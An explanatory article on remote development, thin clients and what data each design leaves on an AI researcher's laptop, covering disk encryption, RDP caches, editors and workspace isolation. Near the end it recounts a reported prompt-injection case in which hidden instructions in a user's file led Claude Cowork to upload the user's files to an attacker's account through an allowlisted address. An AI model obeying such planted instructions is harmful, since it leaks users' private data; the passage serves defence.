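# Keeping code and model weights off laptops with thin clients and remote development environments

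## What a researcher's laptop can hold, and how remote work replaces it

In remote-only development, an organisation keeps its source code, data and models on machines in a data centre or cloud, and staff reach them through laptops that display or steer a session and store little. This appeals to companies that build advanced AI models because people lose laptops, thieves steal them, border officers search them and malware infects them, and a laptop with nothing valuable on it exposes little when this happens. In practice the laptop always holds something, if only the means to log in, so much of the protection depends on what remains there and who could use it.

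### Three assets of very different size

An AI researcher's laptop that nobody has locked down usually holds a full copy of the source code for training and testing models. It also holds logs and charts from experiments, including failed ones that a competitor could then avoid repeating. Notes, slides and months of chat sit in folders and app caches. The laptop also stores credentials, meaning saved passwords, keys for logging in to servers and tokens for cloud services. Sometimes it holds a small trained model as well, since a model with a billion parameters at two bytes each takes up only two gigabytes. Deleting files helps less than people expect. According to *Guide to Storage Encryption Technologies for End User Devices* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Sexton, 2007), from the US standards institute NIST, deletion typically marks a file's space as free and leaves the contents in place until something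 overwrites them.

For security purposes this pile sorts into weights, algorithmic insights and credentials, and keeping data off laptops protects the three unequally.

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on them partly because they are so large. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and copying them is easier to notice or block because one terabyte takes about 22 hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second. Weights also offer a thief the most immediate benefit, since whoever has them can run the model without paying for any of the training. Few people need to read the raw numbers to do their jobs, so a company can keep them on servers with little disruption, and RAND calls for this from its second security level upwards. The study concentrates on large models,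 though, and does not cover a two-gigabyte experiment on a researcher's drive.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up study, describes some that fit in a few lines of pseudocode or a short conversation, and found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. It gives the transformer, the network design underneath modern language models, as an example of a transformative idea that is also compact. The same insight often exists as code, in an internal document and in several people's memories, so taking the code off laptops removes only one of several ways to steal it. A stolen insight is worth less than stolen weights to a thief without computing power, data and engineers, but it may be worth more to a rival that has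 all of these, since it improves every later model too. The study reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

Credentials are smaller still, and their value lies almost entirely in what they give access to. In May 2026, malware hidden in TanStack, a widely used open-source library, reached two employee devices at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers got into a limited set of internal code repositories that those two employees could access and took a small amount of credential material. The company found no sign that they took other code or any customer data. But the repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced the certificates and had to ask every Mac user to update.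 What the two devices could access mattered more than what was on their drives, and remote-only work does not by itself reduce that access.

Losing one of the three assets can also expose another. Credentials can give access to code and weights, and weights reveal part of the model's design.

### What disk encryption covers

Full-disk encryption is the usual protection for a laptop's contents. It scrambles everything on the drive with a secret key. Scarfone and colleagues describe how the software version works. When the computer is turned on, a small program runs first and loads the operating system only after the user enters the correct password or gives another proof of identity. The encryption software then unscrambles each part of the drive as the user opens it and scrambles it again on saving. The user notices almost nothing, and every other program running under the same login can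 read the files normally.

Encryption protects a laptop much less when it is on than when it is off. Microsoft's *Protecting BitLocker from Cold Attacks (and other threats)*, on the encryption built into Windows, explains that after login the keys stay in the computer's memory until the owner shuts it down or hibernates it. Hibernating saves the memory to the drive and cuts the power. Closing the lid often puts the laptop to sleep instead, which leaves the keys in memory, and someone who has the laptop may be able to extract them. Drives that encrypt in their own hardware avoid this particular weakness because their keys never enter main memory.

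Disk encryption does less to stop malware on a running laptop than to stop a thief. Microsoft's *Types of Attacks for Volume Encryption Keys* notes that a malicious program can read any file the user can read, even if the disk is encrypted, and that one running deep in the operating system can also take the encryption key. Encryption also doesn't help if someone forces the owner to type the password.

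Encryption protects a powered-off laptop only if the encryption software has no serious flaw. Ars Technica's *Zero-day exploit completely defeats default Windows 11 BitLocker protections* (2026) reported that in May 2026 a researcher published a method, called YellowKey, that gave anyone holding a Windows 11 laptop complete access to its drive within seconds. It worked against the default setup, in which a security chip inside the laptop stores the key. The Irish government's cybersecurity centre, NCSC (2026), listed three current versions of Windows 11 as affected and rated the flaw 6.8 out of 10, a middling score for a flaw that requires physical access. Microsoft issued a patch in June, according to the security company Eclypsium (2026), but it can't protect a laptop stolen before the patch was installed. Probably the best simple argument for remote work is that a file that was never on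 the drive stays safe even if the encryption later turns out to be broken.

### From opening the lid to the first remote screen

In a typical remote session, an employee unlocks the laptop, called the *endpoint*, and starts a connection program. The program contacts the *gateway*, the internet-facing system that admits endpoints to the company's internal network. The gateway, or an identity service behind it, requires the employee to prove their identity, normally with a password plus a physical security key or a code from a phone. Many companies also check that the laptop belongs to them and has its updates.

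If the login succeeds, the identity service issues a *session token*, a piece of data that proves the user has already logged in. The laptop sends the token with later requests so that the employee does not have to log in again every few minutes. Anyone who copies the token can generally act as that employee until it expires or the company cancels it. This is why OpenAI revoked user sessions, as well as changing credentials, after the TanStack malware.

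The *session broker* then looks up which machine belongs to this employee, or which one is free, wakes it if necessary and connects the laptop to it. That machine is the *remote workspace*, which stores and runs the employee's code. The workspace draws its desktop, compresses the image and sends it to the laptop, which displays it. The laptop sends keystrokes and mouse movements back. The code can stay in the data centre, although anything shown on the screen has, in a sense, left it.

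Designs differ mainly in what they send to the endpoint and in what sort of endpoint receives it:

- A virtual desktop shows the remote workspace's whole desktop, usually by pixel streaming, which means sending compressed pictures in place of files.
- A remote editor runs the code editor's interface on the laptop, while files and programs stay in the remote workspace.
- A synced workspace copies files to the laptop and keeps them in step with a remote copy, so it leaves the most behind.
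- A thin client is an endpoint that runs little more than the connection software.
- A zero client goes further and has no general-purpose operating system and no storage for user data.

A company can combine these, for instance by giving staff virtual desktops and thin clients to view them on.

### A physics laboratory in 1999

The idea of keeping programs and files off the user's own machine predates the laptop. In the 1970s, people used shared mainframe computers through terminals that stored nothing. Personal computers then moved programs and files onto users' own machines, and by the late 1990s some organisations wanted to reverse part of that change.

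In mid-1998, intruders took full control of more than 25 machines at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC), a physics laboratory in California, and used more than 50 accounts. The laboratory cut itself off from most internet services for a week. *NT Security in an Open Academic Environment* (Daly, Buhrmaster and colleagues, 1999) describes what the laboratory's staff did next. They were worried about the business system, which held financial and personnel records. More than 200 people used it through a program on their own PCs. The program connected directly to the database, sent data over the network unprotected, and relied on stored passwords that were easy to decrypt.

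The team moved the program onto a group of terminal servers, Windows machines that each run sessions for many users at once, and put those servers and the database behind a strict filter. PCs could no longer connect to the database and instead received the program's window over an encrypted link. The team had ruled out a firewall around the whole laboratory because the physicists depended on open connections to collaborators around the world. A firewall around only the business staff would have cut them off from the people they served. The team also considered giving each of the business staff two computers, one secure and one open, but rejected this because of the cost and because staff would have had to carry files between the machines on floppy disks.

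The system already had most parts of a modern remote session. Off-site users first connected to a designated entry server, an early form of the gateway. Load-balancing software then picked the least busy terminal server, as a broker would. The team planned to add token cards that generate single-use codes, so that an intercepted password would be useless.

SLAC's setup differs from what an AI company would want in two ways. The endpoints were still full Windows PCs, although the team wiped all 200 and rebuilt them in a hardened configuration. SLAC also shielded its accounts but left research alone, which made it easy to win support for the plan because the scientists saw no new restrictions. An AI company has to put the research itself behind the filter, so the burden falls on the researchers. The paper describes a system that was still new, so it is better evidence that people could work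 this way than that the system kept intruders out.

American government policy then focused for some years on securing the laptop itself. After a breach exposed personal data on roughly 26.5 million military veterans, the White House told agencies in a 2006 memo to encrypt sensitive data on mobile computers. InformIT's *Data Loss and Full Disk Encryption* lists the memo's other requirements, including a second proof of identity, from a separate device, for remote access. RAND's rule that weights stay off laptops came in 2024, and its levels for insights followed in July 2026.

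### Four threats

The SLAC team wanted its design to resist programs that secretly record keystrokes, which shows that it did not expect remote sessions to remove all risk from the user's PC. How much remote sessions help depends on what has gone wrong with that PC.

A lost or stolen laptop is the easiest case to protect against. Whoever has it is often after the hardware, doesn't have the password, and may be holding a machine that is switched off. Disk encryption removes most of the risk, and working only remotely removes much of the rest.

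A laptop seized or tampered with during travel is worse, because the people holding it may have hours to work on it, specialist tools, and the owner in the next room. They may also return it with something added. RAND mentions a USB cable, sold for $180, that can provide full remote control of a device. After such tampering, the next login is a greater danger than the files that were on the drive at the border.

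Attackers can infect a computer with malware remotely, without physical access to it. According to RAND, the breach of the password-manager company LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. Once the employee logs in, an attacker using this kind of malware can see or do much of what the employee can.

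A dishonest employee does not need to break in. Remote work can stop them from leaving with a full copy of the code, and it gives the company one place to record who opened what. It cannot stop anyone from remembering an idea or photographing a screen. This is a large gap in protecting insights, since a single knowledgeable employee can be enough to steal them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe.

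### RAND's five grades of attacker

Any of these threats can come from a teenager or from an intelligence service, and a defence that stops the teenager may not stop the service. The dishonest employee, for example, may be working for an intelligence service. RAND's 2024 study therefore sorts attacks by the resources behind them into five grades, called operational capacities, and the 2026 study uses the same scale. Each grade has a matching security level for weights (SL1 to SL5) and an insight security level (ISL1 to ISL5).

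| Grade | Roughly comparable to | Typical attackers | Matching levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1, ISL1 |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2, ISL2 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3, ISL3 |
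| 4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4, ISL4 |
| 5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states | SL5, ISL5 |

A system at a given security level can likely stop most attacks of that grade. For SL5, RAND says only that one could plausibly claim this. A company may aim for different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

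The fourth grade is a standard operation by a capable state, and the leading countries can run more than 100 of these a year. The budget figure probably understates these operations, because a state that has already built its tools and infrastructure pays little extra to use them on one more target. The numbers come from expert judgement, and the experts RAND consulted agreed much more about what attackers in the first three grades can do than about the fourth and fifth. Dishonest employees are in the third grade despite having almost no budget, because their access makes up for the lack of money. An ordinary laptop thief belongs near the bottom of the scale, and a border seizure on behalf of an intelligence service belongs in the fourth grade or above.

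## What data reaches the laptop in each design

The amount of data a stolen laptop exposes depends heavily on how its owner connected to the remote workspace. Data can cross the network to the laptop, sit in its memory during the session and stay on its disk afterwards. A laptop that is fully shut down exposes only its disk, while one that is asleep or hibernating may also expose its memory.

Suppose a researcher spends a day editing a training script of 1,000 lines, about 40 kilobytes of text. She opens twenty other files, starts a short test run, watches a chart of its progress and asks an AI coding assistant why the run became unstable. That evening someone steals her laptop. It is shut down, but the thief can bypass the disk encryption.

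### Pixel streaming

With pixel streaming, the script stays in the remote workspace and the laptop receives compressed pictures of it. Microsoft's Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP) is a common example, and Microsoft's *Graphics encoding over the Remote Desktop Protocol* describes the steps. The remote machine captures a frame, one complete image of the desktop, and checks it for video. Frames with video go straight to a video codec, the software that compresses moving pictures. For other frames, the machine looks for parts that have changed since the last frame, have only moved, or are already in the laptop's cache. It sorts what it still needs to send into text and images and compresses each with a suitable codec. The connection software encrypts the result and sends it to the laptop, which decrypts, decompresses and displays it.

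About 80% of the graphics data in an average session is text, and Microsoft built a special codec for it. Citrix, another large vendor of virtual desktops, sends text with no loss of detail, according to TechTarget. Users need sharp text to work, so any piece of it left on the laptop is likely to be legible.

RDP sometimes sends data other than pictures of the screen. One extension saves bandwidth by sending the drawing operations that produce an image, as Microsoft explains in the protocol's specification. Another feature, multimedia redirection, sends a video's compressed data to the laptop, which plays it. If the researcher watches a recording of an internal talk this way, her laptop receives the recording itself.

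#### Clipboard, drives, printers, USB and sound

RDP divides one connection into several virtual channels. Microsoft's *Understanding the Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP)* lists separate channels for the display, for attached devices, and for keyboard and mouse activity. Vendors use such channels for *redirection*, which connects the laptop's own devices to the remote desktop so that the user can work with them there.

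Clipboard redirection lets the user copy text in the remote window and paste it into a program on the laptop. Drive redirection makes the laptop's disk appear as a drive on the remote desktop, so anything the user saves to it becomes an ordinary file on the laptop. USB redirection can do the same for a memory stick. Printer redirection sends the document to a printer near the user, and the laptop may write it to disk while it waits in the print queue. Audio redirection plays the remote machine's sound on the laptop and can send the microphone's sound to the remote machine.

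Vendors' security claims can leave these channels out. PCoIP is a streaming protocol that HP sells as part of its Anyware product, and HP states that no data leaves the remote workstation except encrypted pixels. Yet HP's *About PCoIP* lists audio, printers and USB devices among the things the protocol supports. The claim is fair for the display, but a company has to turn off the other channels to make it true of the whole session. (A company choosing a product now should also check how long HP will support this one. Unity's *HP Anyware is being sunset* reports that HP is retiring it, although Unity sells a competitor.)

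In 2025, Microsoft announced that new groups of virtual desktops would start with clipboard, drive, USB and printer redirection turned off (Su, 2025, *Host pool redirection defaults changing in Azure Virtual Desktop*). Existing groups kept their old settings. Two months later, Microsoft extended the change to the Windows machines it rents out individually (Su, 2025, *Enhanced security defaults for Windows 365 Cloud PCs*). Keyboards, mice and webcams still work because they use a separate kind of redirection that covers one function of a device at a time.

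A company can easily think it has the new defaults when it doesn't. Rebuilding one type of shared Cloud PC from the machine's own settings page restores the old, open configuration. To get the new one, an administrator has to rebuild it from the policy page. One administrator commented under Su's announcement that copy and paste still failed after they had followed Microsoft's instructions for turning redirection back on, and others reported the same problem. Microsoft has since begun testing a feature that lets administrators allow or block each of the four channels based on the user, the laptop's state and its network, according to *What's new in Windows 365 Enterprise and Windows 365 Flex*.

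#### Screen fragments on the disk

Even with every redirection off, Microsoft's standard Windows client leaves pieces of the remote screen on the laptop. Insinuator's *Jigsaw RDPuzzle* (2025), an article by three security investigators, explains that the client saves 64-by-64-pixel tiles of the screen so that the server doesn't have to send the same image twice. Each tile has a key, a short number computed from its contents. At the next connection, the client sends its list of keys, and the server skips any tile whose key is on the list. The client stores the tiles on disk by default so that it can reuse them across sessions.

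Each tile takes up 16 kilobytes, and a cache file can grow to about 100 megabytes, after which the client can start another. In a test on one of their own machines, the investigators extracted 6,418 tiles from a single file. A full-HD screen consists of roughly 500 tiles, so the file held enough to cover about twelve screens. At a typical font size, the researcher's 1,000-line script would fill fewer than 4,000 tiles, so in principle one file could hold all of it.

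In practice a thief would probably get much less than that. The client saves only some of what appears on the screen, and the tiles carry no record of where they were, when they appeared or which session they came from, so someone has to piece them together. Free software from the German government's information security office suggests which tiles belong side by side, but Insinuator still warns of significant manual effort, and of cases where the only recovered images are pieces of wallpaper. SCYTHE, a security vendor, estimates that the job takes about ten minutes. Both could be right, since ten minutes may be enough to reconstruct one readable window but far too short for a long script.

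Investigators have recovered useful material from the cache in real incidents. The Insinuator team reconstructed a complete terminal window, a login page and the web address of a file that an attacker had downloaded. Pen Test Partners' *The remote desktop puzzle* describes a case in which the attacker had wiped the machine's usual logs but left the cache, from which investigators extracted more than 8,000 files. Both cases involved intruders, but the cache is stored on whichever machine started the session, which for a remote worker is the laptop.

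Splunk's *Windows RDP Artifacts and Defense Evasion* notes that the same client also saves a small file with the last server's address and the user's preferences. A thief who takes the laptop after the researcher's day therefore finds the server's address and tiles of screen images, some of which probably show parts of her code, her chart and her conversation with the assistant. The cache is optional in the protocol. When it is off, the client keeps tiles only in memory and discards them when the session ends. VPN Central's *Windows Remote Desktop can leave behind image fragments attackers may rebuild* recommends turning it off for administrators and high-risk users where performance allows, and staff at an AI company seem to qualify. The forensic work covers Microsoft's client, so a company that uses another product would have to check what that product leaves on the laptop.

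### A text terminal over SSH

SSH (Secure Shell) is the standard way to log in to a remote Linux machine and type commands. The laptop sends keystrokes over an encrypted connection, and the remote machine returns characters and codes for colour and cursor position. The researcher can edit her script in a terminal editor such as Vim. Vim and the file stay on the remote machine, and the laptop receives the about fifty lines shown on the screen, then more as she scrolls.

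Her laptop receives exact text this way, so nothing has to be pieced together. The terminal program also keeps earlier output in memory, often thousands of lines, so that she can scroll back to it. If she prints the whole script with one command, the laptop holds a perfect copy, usually only until she closes the window. But some terminal programs save their contents to disk so that they can restore windows after a restart, and some people deliberately log their sessions to a file.

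A company has less control over copying from an SSH terminal than with pixel streaming. An administrator can disable a virtual desktop's clipboard on the server, because the laptop receives only a picture. With a terminal, the laptop receives the text and draws it locally, so the user can copy it without involving the server. The user can also transfer whole files over the same SSH login unless the administrator disables this on the server.

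The files used to log in reliably stay on the disk. Many people log in with a key pair, keeping the public key on the server and the private key in a file on the laptop. The same folder normally holds a list of servers the laptop has connected to, and often a settings file with their addresses and user names. The thief therefore learns which servers exist. If the researcher didn't protect her private key with a passphrase, the thief may also be able to log in to them. She could have avoided this by keeping the private key inside a physical security key, or by using certificates that expire after a few hours.

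The assistant's conversation could be stored on either machine. GitHub documents that Copilot CLI, its AI assistant for the terminal, saves a complete record of every session in files on the machine where it runs. The record stays in the remote workspace if the researcher starts Copilot CLI inside her SSH session, but it is saved on the laptop if she starts it there and pastes in her error messages.

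### A remote editor

A remote editor feels like an ordinary program on the laptop, but only part of it runs there. Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's free code editor, installs a small server program in the remote workspace and keeps its windows and menus on the laptop. The two parts communicate through an encrypted SSH tunnel, according to VS Code's *Remote Development FAQ*.

With Visual Studio Code's remote development tools, the project folder stays on the remote machine, but when the researcher opens her script, the editor loads the whole file into the laptop's memory so that she can type and scroll without waiting for the network. *VS Code Remote Development* advertises that no source code needs to be on the local machine, which is true of the project folder but not of the files she opens. By evening, 21 complete files have passed through her laptop, even if she looked at only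 a few lines of most of them. With pixel streaming or a terminal, the laptop would have received only what she scrolled past.

#### Extensions and saved passwords

Visual Studio Code's *Supporting Remote Development and GitHub Codespaces* divides editor extensions into two kinds. UI extensions, such as colour themes and keyboard layouts, always run on the laptop and cannot directly open files in the remote workspace or run its tools. Workspace extensions, such as debuggers, run on the remote machine with the code. However, users can force an extension to run on the laptop by changing one setting, and an extension that changes how the keyboard edits text needs access to the text in the open window.

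The editor gives extensions a secure store for passwords and access tokens, which is always on the user's laptop, even when the extension runs remotely. If the researcher types a token for the company's experiment-tracking service into an extension running in the data centre, the editor saves it on her laptop. The editor first encrypts the token using the laptop's operating system, which helps mainly against someone who has the drive but not her login. Extensions can also save data in an unencrypted general store. Microsoft advises against putting secrets there, but a careless extension author may do it anyway.

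#### Forwarded ports and keys

The researcher's chart of her test run comes from a small web server in the remote workspace. The editor *forwards* the port, which means it carries the web page through its own tunnel to the laptop's browser. This works even if a firewall blocks the port from outside. Browsers routinely save parts of the pages they display, so the chart may stay on the laptop's disk. The desktop version of the editor can forward any ordinary network connection, including one to a database.

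SSH agent forwarding lets the researcher use her laptop's key from inside the workspace, for example to fetch code from the company's repository server. A program on the laptop keeps the unlocked key in memory and signs login requests that arrive from the workspace. The private key never leaves the laptop, so the workspace doesn't need a copy. But the laptop's key now also gives access to the code repository, and anyone who takes over the workspace can use the key while the researcher is connected.

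#### Old versions, unsaved edits and chats

VS Code keeps a history of every file the user edits, and for remote files it stores that history on the remote machine rather than the laptop. Each save adds an entry with the file's full contents, up to 50 entries per file for files of up to 256 kilobytes, according to the release notes that introduced the feature, Visual Studio Code's *March 2022 (version 1.66)* (2022). A bug report from a user of Cursor, an AI-focused editor built on VS Code, supports the point about storage location. The report, *Remote-SSH reconnect triggers mass Undo Create Diff* (July 2026), includes history entries for remote files that the user found in a folder on the server.

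Whether unsaved edits reach the laptop is less certain. Visual Studio Code's *Hot Exit in Insiders* (2016) describes how the editor periodically backs up files with unsaved changes so that it can restore them after a crash. Microsoft designed this before the editor could work remotely, so a company would need to check which machine receives the backup of a remote file.

Conversations with AI assistants are probably the most valuable data a remote editor leaves on the laptop. By default, Visual Studio Code records the user's messages and the assistant's replies in a local database, along with the names of the repository, branch and files involved, according to its *Save, sync, and query session history*. A separate feature that uploads this history to the user's GitHub account is off by default, and a company can forbid it. Before uploading, the editor tries to remove passwords and keys, but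 Microsoft warns that it may miss some.

In a remote session, it is not always obvious whether "local" refers to the laptop or the remote host. According to Visual Studio Code's *Manage agent sessions in VS Code*, users who can't find an earlier session should connect to the host where it runs, so an AI agent working in the remote workspace seems to leave its record there. Cursor, however, keeps chat history on the laptop even during an SSH connection to a remote server, according to a reply on its support forum under *Using chathistory on ssh sessions*.

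To get help with her unstable run, the researcher has to explain in the chat what she is trying and what went wrong, and the assistant may reply with a clear summary of the method and a corrected piece of code. A page of this could be more useful than the script to someone after algorithmic insights. If she uses Cursor, the thief finds none of her source files in a project folder but may find a plain-English explanation of her idea. With either editor, the thief also finds the names of files she opened recently, her SSH key, some encrypted tokens and possibly the chart.

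### An editor in a browser tab

The same editor can run in a web browser, with nothing to install on the laptop, as in GitHub Codespaces, a service that provides ready-made cloud workspaces. The browser downloads the editor as a web page and then the text of each file the user opens, so the laptop still holds complete copies of those files in memory.

The browser version has fewer ways to leave data on the laptop. UI extensions don't work there unless they can also run remotely, according to Visual Studio Code's *VS Code Server*. Codespaces in a browser forwards only web traffic, so the researcher can see her chart but can't connect a database program on her laptop to a remote database. She doesn't need an SSH key, but the browser holds a session token, usually in a cookie.

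However, browsers store data on the laptop's disk, including cookies, saved pages, and a database called IndexedDB that websites can write to. According to the Visual Studio Code release notes, the web version of VS Code can store file history there when it has no file system to write to. *Make storage local to the remote server*, a change to code-server, open-source software that provides VS Code through a browser, moved the user's settings out of the browser. The editor's state stayed in IndexedDB because moving it was not easy.

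A thief who takes the researcher's laptop after a day in the browser would probably find a token that may already have expired, the addresses she visited, pieces of saved pages and perhaps some details of what she had open. An administrator can easily remove all of this by setting the browser to erase site data whenever it closes. Enforcing the browser-only rule is harder, because a user can open the same codespace in the desktop editor, which leaves the same data on the laptop as any remote editor. The file list in a browser editor also usually has a download command, which saves a copy of the file to the disk with one click.

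### A synced workspace

Some developers want the files on the laptop so that they can use their own tools and keep working when the connection drops. A synchronisation program first copies the whole project folder to the laptop, then copies any later change on either side to the other. The developer edits the local copy, and the remote workspace runs the updated version a moment later.

If the laptop is stolen after a day's work, it contains the script, the twenty files the developer opened and every other file in the project, including ones she has never looked at. If the project folder includes data from Git, the system most programmers use to track versions, the laptop also holds earlier versions, code deleted long ago and notes on why people made each change. This is hardly different from an ordinary developer's laptop, and protecting the data depends almost entirely on disk encryption.

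Because the files are now local, VS Code also stores its file history on the laptop, keeping up to 50 old versions of each file. For a 40-kilobyte script, this takes at most two megabytes, too little for anyone to notice. The history is stored outside the project folder, so the old versions remain on the laptop after an administrator removes the synced folder at the end of a project.

A company that allows synced workspaces can limit what they copy. Most synchronisation programs accept a list of things to leave out, such as datasets, files containing passwords and *checkpoints* (copies of a model's weights saved during training). Someone has to keep this list up to date, because any new kind of file that isn't on it will be copied to the laptop. Copying only a few named folders is safer.

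### Checking and reducing what stays

Vendors' documentation leaves some of these questions open, and the answers can change with an update, but a company can test a design itself. A tester puts an unusual made-up phrase in a test file, works on the file for a day under that design, shuts the laptop down and searches a copy of its drive for the phrase. The search won't find the phrase in images, so after testing pixel streaming, the tester also needs to look through the cached tiles.

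Every design requires users to log in, whatever the settings in the table below, and can leave login credentials on the laptop. A thief can do less with credentials that expire quickly or that work only with a separate physical key.

| Design | In memory during the session | On disk after shutdown | Settings that reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel streaming | The current screen and recent tiles | Screen fragments and the last server's address (Microsoft's Windows client); any files saved through redirection | Turn off the persistent bitmap cache; turn off clipboard, drive, printer and USB redirection, and check that older machines have the same settings |
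| SSH terminal | Text on the screen and earlier output; often an unlocked key | Private key and list of servers; sometimes saved terminal text | Keep the key in a physical security key or use short-lived certificates; turn off window restoring and session logs; block file transfer on the server |
| Remote editor | Full text of every open file | SSH key, encrypted tokens, recent file names, saved web pages; possibly AI chats and unsaved edits | Turn off local chat history where the editor allows it, and chat uploads; restrict extensions, port forwarding and agent forwarding; erase browser data on closing |
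| Browser tab | Full text of every open file | Cookies, saved pages, editor state; sometimes old file versions; any downloads | Erase site data on closing; block downloads; block access from the desktop editor |
| Synced workspace | Whatever files are in use | The whole project, often with its Git history; up to 50 old versions of each edited file; login details | Copy only named folders; leave out Git data where possible; turn off the editor's local history and delete existing entries |

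## The remote workspace and the boundary around the weights

When 500 researchers work remotely, their code, experiment logs and credentials are in one data centre, often on shared machines. A company can watch and repair one data centre more easily than 500 laptops, but a single mistake there can expose everyone's work at once, whereas someone who steals a researcher's laptop gets one copy of the code and one person's credentials.

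A remote workspace is usually a virtual machine or a container. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software and has its own operating system. A container is lighter. Its programs have their own files but share the operating system's core, called the kernel, with the other containers on the same server.

### Disposable workspaces

Companies often build workspaces from an *image*, a saved template that contains the operating system, tools and settings. An administrator prepares and tests the image once, and the system copies it for each workspace. When a researcher logs off, the system can delete her workspace, along with any malware in it, and give her a fresh copy the next morning. Administrators can also add a security update to the image once instead of installing it on every workspace, and researchers receive it with their next copy.

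According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, when its model Claude runs code on the claude.ai website, each session gets its own container on the company's servers, and the files last only as long as the session. An attacker therefore has little to damage, but users can't keep a workspace from one session to the next.

Researchers could not work for long in workspaces that start empty each time, because they need their half-finished code, editor settings and earlier results. The usual compromise is to keep each researcher's home folder and attach it to each new workspace, but anything harmful in the folder then comes back too. The folder may contain scripts that run at login, as well as memory and instruction files that AI coding agents read when they start. Anthropic warns that malicious instructions in such files reload with every session, so the memory an agent keeps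 between sessions is a growing risk.

The image also needs protection, since a change to it spreads to every workspace built from it. At its third security level, RAND recommends keeping a read-only reference copy, or "gold image", of all software that matters to the security of the weights, and frequently comparing the running software against it. A mismatch may come from a break-in or an administrator's mistake, and RAND recommends correcting both, because small mistakes gradually weaken a system. The comparison can't catch malicious code that was already in the image when someone approved it.

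### Isolation between users

Two researchers' workspaces may run on the same physical server, so a program that breaks out of one into the server underneath can reach the other. Containers generally provide weaker isolation than virtual machines because they share a kernel, and a flaw in it may expose all of them. Anthropic adds gVisor, open-source software that sits between a container and the kernel and handles most of the container's requests itself. Under RAND's third level, machines that store weights, or the keys that protect them, may not run less secure applications or share hardware with a cloud provider's other customers.

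Shared services can undo this separation. Nearly every workspace needs a code repository, somewhere to write logs and a package server, which supplies software libraries. If many workspaces can write to the same package server, an attacker in one of them can leave a malicious package there for the others to install. If the package server can reach the internet and the workspaces can't, the attacker may also be able to reach the internet through it.

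Isolation hinders defenders as well as attackers. Anthropic's business customers asked why their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine where Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent, runs its code. The isolation that contained the agent also kept the security software out. Administrators can retrieve event logs later, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company that gives every researcher a virtual machine should therefore expect to install monitoring inside each one.

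### Credentials that expire

A workspace needs its own credentials to fetch code, read datasets and start jobs on other machines. Developers also leave credentials in code. RAND cites an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes saved to GitHub contain an unprotected secret, such as a password or access key. A company that moves all its code to one place also moves these secrets there.

Short-lived credentials help in a workspace as they do on a laptop. Claude Cowork keeps the user's long-term credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the machine a token with fewer permissions that works for one session. The company can cancel this token without affecting the user's own login. OpenAI applied a similar idea to its staff in 2024. McKay's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes an internal tool called AccessManager that gives researchers only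 the permissions they need, for a limited time. RAND's third level also requires everyone to periodically renew their access to the weights and the code that guards them.

Credential expiry works best against an attacker who copies a credential and leaves, because one who still controls the workspace can wait for the next token.

### Outbound connections

Code that never reaches a laptop can still leave the data centre if the workspace can connect freely to the internet. The standard defence is an allowlist, which blocks every outbound connection except those to approved addresses.

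Anthropic learned from an outside security report that an allowlist can work as designed and still let data out. Claude Cowork's allowlist included the address of Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. In the reported attack, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account on the same Anthropic service. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the list.

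Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving everything anyone can do there. It fixed the problem with a filter that also checks each request's token and rejects any except the one issued to that virtual machine. The same problem affects a research workspace whose allowlist includes a public code-hosting or storage service, because the attacker can open an account there too. Across its failures, Anthropic noticed that the widely used isolation software had been dependable and that the part that failed was a filter the company had built itself.

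### The management plane

The *management plane* is the set of tools administrators use to create workspaces, change images, assign machines to people and fix problems. It usually includes the session broker, which connects a laptop to its workspace. Someone who controls the management plane can copy any workspace's disk, add a program to future images or open a session on any desktop. Isolating users from each other does not prevent this, because administrators must be able to bypass that isolation.

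According to RAND, the attacker who breached Uber in 2022 used trickery to obtain an employee's credentials and get past the authentication app. The attacker then used the credentials to enter Uber's console for SentinelOne, a security product installed across the company's machines, and ran code on more machines from there. The console has this capability because defenders need to run code on those machines too.

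RAND's interviewees also described "break glass" accounts, which give a few people emergency access to very sensitive material, sometimes including all the relevant encryption keys. Some of these people work in legal or compliance roles and have little technical training. RAND is particularly concerned about these accounts because they bypass many of the other defences.

A common safeguard is to require a second person to approve changes. OpenAI was already doing this for its research infrastructure in 2024, according to McKay. RAND warns that the rule gives little protection if the software has a way to force a change through, or if someone can edit the files directly. RAND's fourth security level adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that controls access to weights can take effect. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over several employees' devices could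 propose and approve a change in one night. The same delay would make sense for changes to workspace images.

### Two boundaries

A company that works remotely has two boundaries to defend. The laptop boundary lies between the laptop and the workspace, and the weight boundary lies between the workspace and the weights. **A thin client secures only the laptop boundary.**

Suppose the researcher has a zero client, logs in with a physical security key, and can read the folder that holds the company's newest model from her remote workspace. Every program she runs there can generally read it too, including a software library that someone has tampered with. That library can send the weights out over the data centre's own connection instead of through her screen. At 10 gigabits per second, a common speed for servers, a terabyte takes about 13 minutes. Moving her work off the laptop protects the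 code that would have been stored on it, but also gives every program she runs a much faster connection for sending data out.

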